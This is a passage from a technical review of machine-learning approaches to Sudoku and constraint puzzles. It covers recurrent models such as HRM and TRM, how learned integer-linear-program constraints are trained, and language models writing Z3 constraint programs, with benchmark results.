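Later neural Sudoku solvers have mostly dropped the graph and kept the board at 9 by 9. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters and two recurrent parts. The fast part updates several times for each update of the slow part, and the network's answer comes from the slow part. They also introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of very hard puzzles. Models usually train on only 1,000 of its puzzles, plus altered copies of them. HRM solved 55.0 per cent of the benchmark's test puzzles.

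*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two parts with one two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM revises a scratch state six times, then revises its draft answer, and repeats the cycle. With 5 million parameters, it solved 87.4 per cent of the puzzles.

Accuracy has since risen close to 100 per cent. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) reached 91.2 per cent with a simpler version of TRM, and 96.7 per cent when they ran it four times as long on each puzzle. They list 98.75 per cent for a variant that chooses among many parallel attempts and 99.90 per cent for a network trained to remove noise from corrupted grids.

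*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that solved 99.999 per cent of puzzles with only 800,000 parameters. It tracks 729 possible cell-and-digit pairs, as the binarized model does. The network crosses out candidates, and when it gets stuck, a search program fixes one cell to the digit the network ranks highest and continues. Reusing one network many times evidently works very well for 9 by 9 Sudoku even without a constraint graph, though the most accurate of these systems adds an explicit search.

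These scores don't bear on value-set invariance, because the test boards have the same nine digits as the training boards. Other recent tests change something else:

- *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several such networks on unseen Sudokus, all of them 9 by 9.
- *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) makes the test puzzles harder, with 47 to 64 blanks against 39 to 50 in training. This is nearly the reverse of the Delhi tests, where the boards grew and the share of blanks fell.
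- Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, vary the rules of Sudoku-like puzzles. A network that received the rules as a symbolic description solved 99 per cent of puzzles with new combinations of familiar rules. On rules whose components had never appeared together in training, the description made it do worse than a network with no information about the rules.

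Davis and colleagues tested their system on larger boards using Snowflake Sudoku, a puzzle made of joined hexagons with six cells each. After training on puzzles of six to eight hexagons, the system solved 99.4 per cent of puzzles with nine or ten. After training on puzzles of four to six hexagons, it solved 77.2 per cent of puzzles with seven to ten and gave wrong answers to 15.8 per cent. Cells take values from 1 to 6 in puzzles of every size, so the larger puzzles contained no new values.

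Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues (2026) report the closest later test of value-set invariance in *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*. They point out that HRM and TRM have the same limit as the RRN, since each symbol needs its own learned embedding. Their model keeps a state for every pair of cell and symbol and uses one shared embedding for all ordinary symbols, much like the binarized model. It alternates between passing information across cells and across symbols. After training only on 9 by 9 boards, it solved 93.73 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme and 95.46 per cent of 4 by 4 boards. HRM and TRM solved no 4 by 4 boards, even though these use only digits that appear in 9 by 9 boards.

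The new model solved none of the 216 Sudokus at 16 by 16 and none of the 42 at 25 by 25. It filled 51.95 per cent of the blank cells correctly on the 16 by 16 boards and 31.49 per cent on the 25 by 25 boards. These scores are well above chance, and Freinschlag and colleagues describe the result as generalising beyond the training data, but the model cannot usefully solve larger Sudokus.

The older Delhi models did better than the 2026 model on 16 by 16 puzzles. Even if all of the multi-valued model's errors fell on blank cells, it filled at least 87 per cent of them correctly. The test puzzles differ, and those in the Delhi set may well be easier, but the most obvious difference between the systems is the constraint graph. The Delhi models receive the boundaries of the new 4 by 4 boxes, while the 2026 model receives only each cell's position and has to extend what it learned from 3 by 3 boxes.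 Its success with 2 by 2 boxes suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, unless those small puzzles are easy enough to solve mostly from rows and columns. Giving the 2026 model the graph and testing it again on the same boards would help show how much the graph matters.

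## Learning or writing explicit constraints for a solver

The networks in the two ICLR papers produce the answer themselves. In two later projects, the Delhi group used a symbolic solver to find the answer. One project learns the solver's constraints from solved puzzles, and the other has a language model write them from an English description.

### Sudoku as an integer linear program

Nandwani, Ranjan and colleagues (2022), in *A Solver-Free Framework for Scalable Learning in Neural ILP Architectures*, express the constraints as an integer linear program (ILP). An ILP asks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints and make a linear cost as low as possible:

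$$\arg\min_{z \in \mathbb{Z}^n} \; c^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az + b \ge 0.$$

Here $z$ is the list of $n$ unknown numbers, and $c$ gives the weight of each in the objective. Each row of the matrix $A$ and the matching entry of $b$ form one constraint.

A 4 by 4 Sudoku needs four yes/no variables per cell, or 64 in all. Let $z_{rcd}$ be 1 if the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ holds digit $d$, and 0 otherwise. The equation

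$$z_{131} + z_{132} + z_{133} + z_{134} = 1$$

means that the third cell of the top row holds exactly one digit. Similar equations put each digit exactly once in every row, column and box. The standard formulation has 64 equations for this grid, and 324 equations in 729 variables for a 9 by 9 grid. An equation fits the general form as a pair of inequalities.

Each clue that an answer satisfies lowers its cost by 1, so the solution to the small example puzzle, which has seven clues, costs −7. In visual Sudoku, where the puzzle is a picture with handwritten digits, a neural network scores every possible digit for each cell. These scores set the costs, and the solver searches for the valid grid that best agrees with them. It can therefore replace a misread digit that doesn't fit with the others.

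If $A$ and $b$ were known, any ILP solver could take over from there. The task is to learn them from solved puzzles.

### Training without the solver

The obvious way to train such a system is to solve the ILP with the current constraints, compare the answer with the stored solution, and adjust the constraints, as CombOptNet does (introduced by Anselm Paulus and colleagues in 2021). With 10,000 training puzzles, it has to solve 10,000 ILPs in each pass through the data. ILPs are NP-hard in general, and the early ones can be especially slow to solve because their constraints are still almost random.

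Nandwani and colleagues avoid these calls by treating each constraint as a classifier. A linear constraint defines a flat boundary, or hyperplane, with allowed points on one side and forbidden points on the other. A correct solution must lie on the allowed side of every boundary, while a wrong answer only has to lie on the forbidden side of at least one.

Take the earlier two-cell puzzle, in which each cell holds 0 or 1 and the two must differ. Suppose the stored solution is (1,0), and the two constraints being learned currently read

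$$z_1 + z_2 \ge 1.2 \quad \text{and} \quad z_1 + z_2 \le 2.3.$$

The correct answer has a sum of 1, so the lower limit wrongly excludes it. The wrong answer (1,1) has a sum of 2, and both limits accept it. Training pushes the lower limit below 1 and the upper limit, which is the boundary closer to (1,1), below 2. The lower limit has to stay above 0 to exclude the other wrong answer, (0,0). The limits might settle at 0.5 and 1.5, and the only whole number between those is 1.

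These constraints also accept (0,1), as they should, since it obeys the rule. If a clue fixes the first cell as 1, the cost has to separate the two valid answers. With a cost of $-z_1$, the answer (1,0) costs −1 and (0,1) costs 0. During training, the program therefore adds one more constraint, which forbids any answer costing more than the stored solution $y^*$:

$$c^\top z \le c^\top y^*.$$

This excludes (0,1) and turns learning the cost into learning one more boundary.

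The loss uses the signed distance from a point to boundary $i$,

$$d_i(z) = \frac{a_i^\top z + b_i}{|a_i|},$$

which is positive on the allowed side. With $m$ constraints, the loss for the correct solution $y^*$ and for one wrong answer $y^-$ is

$$L_+ = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{0,\ \mu^+ - d_i(y^*)\}, \qquad L_- = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} w_i \max\{0,\ \mu^- + d_i(y^-)\}.$$

The margins $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ keep points from lying on a boundary. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and favour whichever boundary comes closest to rejecting the wrong answer, or rejects it most firmly. Early in training, the program spreads the weight over many boundaries because it is too soon to tell which one should reject the answer. Later, it puts nearly all the weight on one. Another term discourages the program from learning the same constraint twice.

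The training data contain only correct solutions, so the program generates its own wrong answers. It makes most of them by changing a few variables in a correct solution. Changing one variable leaves a cell with no digit or two digits, while replacing a digit changes two variables. The program generates 2,916 of these wrong answers for each 9 by 9 solution. It also picks points close to the current boundaries, where classification is hardest, and uses the solutions to other training puzzles. Those solutions obey all the rules of Sudoku, so the program can reject them only by using the cost function, which helps to train the network that reads the digits.

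### Results on typed and handwritten puzzles

The researchers trained on 10,000 puzzles of each size, tested on 1,000, and capped each training run at 12 hours. They compared their method, ILP-Loss, with CombOptNet, the RRN and SATNet, a 2019 system that learns logical constraints by relaxing them into a continuous problem. The table gives board accuracy in per cent and the training time for 9 by 9 puzzles.

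| System | Typed, 6 by 6 | Typed, 9 by 9 | Minutes | Handwritten, 6 by 6 | Handwritten, 9 by 9 | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ILP-Loss | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 92 |
| RRN | 99.1 | 91.3 | 110 | 97.5 | 71.1 | 97 |
| SATNet | 96.8 | 28.5 | 299 | 80.8 | 17.8 | 205 |
| CombOptNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 720 | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 720 |

CombOptNet ran out of time even on 4 by 4 boards, which ILP-Loss learned in about a minute. Unlike ILP-Loss, the RRN had the constraint graph, but it lost 20 points when the digits were handwritten, while ILP-Loss lost less than two. ILP-Loss probably lost less because an exact solver can use the whole board to correct a misread digit.

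The training times slightly understate how long the method takes because they exclude validation, when the program does call a solver to decide which version of the constraints to keep. The researchers sped up those calls by giving the solver the known answers as hints.

Sudoku also suits the method unusually well because every puzzle has the same precise rules. In a knapsack task, the systems had to infer prices, weights and a weight limit from sentences, then choose the most valuable set of items within that limit. ILP-Loss found the best set in 71.4 per cent of cases with 10 items and 28.4 per cent with 30. CombOptNet found it in 63.2 per cent of cases with 10 items and in none with 30.

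Calling the solver during training is sometimes better than avoiding it. In a task that matched points between two photographs, solving the ILP took little time compared with running the image network. Adding the solver's current wrong answers to the training examples raised accuracy from 81.8 to 84.6 per cent with four points, and from 76.2 to 78.6 per cent with seven. Those wrong answers are especially useful because they always satisfy the current constraints.

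Unlike the earlier models, the system is not value-set invariant. Its constraints for a 9 by 9 board refer to 729 particular variables and can't be applied to a 16 by 16 board, even though the rule is the same. Nandwani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that solving 9 by 9 puzzles with the learned constraints can be slow and that people may not be able to read the constraints. Unreadable constraints weaken the safety argument for symbols, because the solver guarantees only that its answer satisfies the learned constraints, and people who can't read them can't check that they are correct.

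### A more economical way to learn the rules

Defresne, Barbe and Schiex, whose system also solved the Delhi group's many-solution Sudokus, used a more restricted form of constraint. For each pair of cells, their network outputs a table with a cost for every combination of two digits. A correct table puts a high cost on equal digits if the cells share a row, and the same cost on every combination if the cells are unrelated. The exact solver toulbar2 then finds the grid with the lowest total cost.

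This method also does not use the solver during training. In AIhub's *Bridging the gap between learning and reasoning* (2023), Defresne explains that the program hides one cell of a solved grid and checks whether the current rules predict its digit from the others. The simplest version learned only the rules for rows, because the other eight digits in a row already determine the ninth and the columns and boxes add nothing. Hiding more cells at random made the program learn the remaining rules.

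The article reports training on 200 grids in 15 minutes. Schiex's *A neuro-symbolic approach to learn How to solve (serious) puzzles from solutions* reports 100 grids and three minutes, with perfect accuracy on puzzles that have the minimum 17 clues. ILP-Loss used 10,000 puzzles. Much of the saving in training data probably comes from the form of the constraints, since every Sudoku rule concerns a pair of cells. A knapsack's weight limit is a single inequality in an ILP, but it is harder to split into constraints on pairs.

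On visual Sudoku, Schiex reports 93.4 per cent on a harder version of the task than the one on which ILP-Loss reached 98.3 per cent. Schiex's training solutions left out the digits shown in the pictures, so the system had to learn what the handwritten symbols meant as well as the rules. ILP-Loss trained on complete solutions, which include the correct digit for every clue.

Schiex's comparison also includes a non-neural method by Christian Bessiere and colleagues that learned the rules from 200 grids in about 36 seconds. Sudoku with typed digits therefore doesn't need neural learning, even when the rules aren't given. A neural network is more useful in protein design, where Schiex's team trained one to predict from a protein's structure how well different amino acids fit together. Their system recovered 48.4 per cent of the amino acids in natural proteins, compared with 45.9 per cent for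 ProteinMPNN, a purely neural method.

### Having a language model write the constraints

Often people know the rules but haven't put them in a form that a solver accepts. In *PuzzleBench*, Mittal, Kartik and colleagues (2024) studied whether a language model could translate the rules into such a form. They revised the paper in March 2025, renaming the problem set FCoReBench and the method SymPro-LM (originally Puzzle-LM).

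The first version had 31 kinds of problem, including Sudoku, graph colouring and knapsack, and the revision has 40. Each kind comes with rules in English, a description of the input and output formats, and a few small solved examples. The test instances are usually larger and may have too many solutions to list, so a program checks whether an answer is valid. The researchers removed the puzzles' names and reworded the rules to make it harder for a model to rely on memorization.

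In SymPro-LM, the language model never sees the puzzle that the system finally has to solve. It writes a Python program that can turn any instance into constraints for the solver Z3. For Sudoku, the program would do roughly this:

```
read the size n and the clues from a file
for every cell:                  1 <= value <= n
for every clue:                  value == clue
for every row, column and box:   all values differ
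ask Z3 for a solution and write it out as a grid
```

The system then runs the program on the solved examples. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives a wrong answer, the language model receives the error and the example and writes a new version. This continues for up to four rounds. The system repeats the whole process five times and keeps the program that does best on the examples. After that, solving another puzzle requires no language model.

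Since $n$ is a parameter of the program, the same program works for 4 by 4 and 16 by 16 boards, although Z3 may take longer on the larger boards. The 2022 graph networks needed a special design to generalize partly across board sizes. But the problem here is easier in one important respect, because somebody has already stated the rules.

The researchers compared SymPro-LM with having the model answer directly after seeing two examples, write an ordinary program that solves the puzzle itself (PAL), or translate each instance separately into constraints (Logic-LM). In the 2025 version, with GPT-4-Turbo and before any correction, SymPro-LM beat direct answers by 21.6 percentage points, Logic-LM by 16.8 and PAL by 3.5. Four rounds of correction then added 21.0 points to SymPro-LM and 12.5 to PAL, widening the gap between them to about 12.

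The February 2024 version gives the full scores, again for GPT-4-Turbo and in per cent:

| Method | First attempt | After correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 30.5 | – |
| Logic-LM | 37.3 | 39.9 |
| PAL | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| SymPro-LM | 60.5 | 93.6 |

The last column compares PAL and SymPro-LM fairly but is a little unfair to Logic-LM, which received feedback only on syntax errors. The other two received feedback on wrong answers and had five runs each. Mittal and colleagues think SymPro-LM gains more from correction because its programs only state what a solution must satisfy, while PAL's must also specify how to search for one. PAL's programs often tried every possibility and ran out of time. SymPro-LM's advantage also depended on the model. With Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model, PAL scored slightly higher after correction, at 37.9 per cent to SymPro-LM's 36.7.

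SymPro-LM's failures came from translating problems into constraints. GPT-4-Turbo got eight of the 31 problems right on the first attempt and 17 more after correction, but six never reached 100 per cent accuracy. Some of those six require a path through a grid or graph, which is awkward to express as constraints. In a problem about finding a clique, a set of points all connected to one another, the model's first program also required every neighbour of a chosen point to be in the set. Z3 would have solved this incorrect version of the problem, but a solved example exposed the mistake.

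### Whether current models still need a solver

GPT-4-Turbo's scores date from early 2024 and are weak evidence of what a model can do in late 2026. He and Wang posted *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* in December 2025 but mostly tested GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Their results are a better guide to which problems benefit from a solver than to how much they benefit.

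The experiments used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, with what pet, and so on. A puzzle with six houses and six features has $(6!)^6$ possible arrangements, or about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$. GPT-4o solved 28.2 per cent of the puzzles by reasoning in text, and 71.7 per cent when it saw one worked example and wrote Python for a constraint solver. On the hard puzzles, the scores were 8.9 and 62.1 per cent. Even CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, solved 20.0 per cent of the hard puzzles with the solver. Without the worked example, GPT-4o's overall score with Python was only 38.1 per cent.

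On EntailmentBank, where a model has to connect everyday scientific facts to a conclusion, the order reversed. GPT-4o scored 81.8 per cent in text and 27.4 per cent when it wrote Prolog, a logic programming language. The facts rely on background knowledge that a reader fills in without noticing, and the Prolog programs left it out. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs a large search but little unstated knowledge. Mathematics can benefit too. *SymCode*, by Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, raised accuracy by up to 13.6 points by having models write code for a symbolic algebra library.

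Solvers would still be useful even if stronger models solved all of ZebraLogic in text, as they may well do. A model that reasons in text has to write out every guess it makes and abandons, and larger puzzles can require exponentially more guesses. A solver does the same work with far less computation. The need for a solver is therefore partly a matter of efficiency, and the puzzle size at which one becomes worthwhile should rise as models improve. In *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues present a benchmark suited to finding that size. Models must answer 43 kinds of optimisation problem without code or solvers.

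In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Kong, Zhang and Liu observe that neural solvers keep breaking constraints when test puzzles differ from training puzzles, even when the network's confidence is high. They argue that symbolic methods should certify each answer where constraints are strict and answers are easy to check, as in Sudoku.

This argument supports using a checker more strongly than it supports using a solver. A neural network with a checker attached would never release an invalid grid. But it might fail to find a valid one, and unlike a complete solver with enough time, it couldn't prove that none exists. With either approach, the guarantee depends on the rules being correct. ILP-Loss learns its rules and SymPro-LM translates them, so both can produce an answer that satisfies every stated constraint and is still wrong.

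### Who supplies the symbols

A model might solve an unfamiliar puzzle by reading its rules, then writing and running a search program. Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI can fairly count this as a success if the combination does better than the network alone. The 2024 results fit this reading well, because GPT-4-Turbo's score tripled when Z3 did the search.

Someone who shares Sutton's view can point out that nobody designed the model for constraint puzzles. It learned to program from general training data, and the constraint graph, the binarized nodes and the hyperplanes were all unnecessary. *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* offers some support. It compares Scallop, which trains a neural network to work with a symbolic program, with general models that are only prompted and use the same kind of program. As the general models got larger, the advantage of special training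 mostly disappeared, although a considerable gap remained on a task involving leaves. According to the paper, the main unsolved problem is getting a model to work out the symbols and the program by itself.

SymPro-LM goes only part of the way towards that. People wrote Z3, stated the rules, supplied the solved examples and told the model to use a solver. PAL, which didn't have Z3, scored 27 points lower in 2024, which suggests that SymPro-LM's results depended heavily on the hand-built solver. But a basic backtracking search is a textbook exercise, and models have become much better at programming since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. Repeating the comparison with a 2026 model would show how much a ready-made solver still adds. If the model also had to infer the rules from solved puzzles, as ILP-Loss does, the test would be closer to the problem the Delhi group started with.
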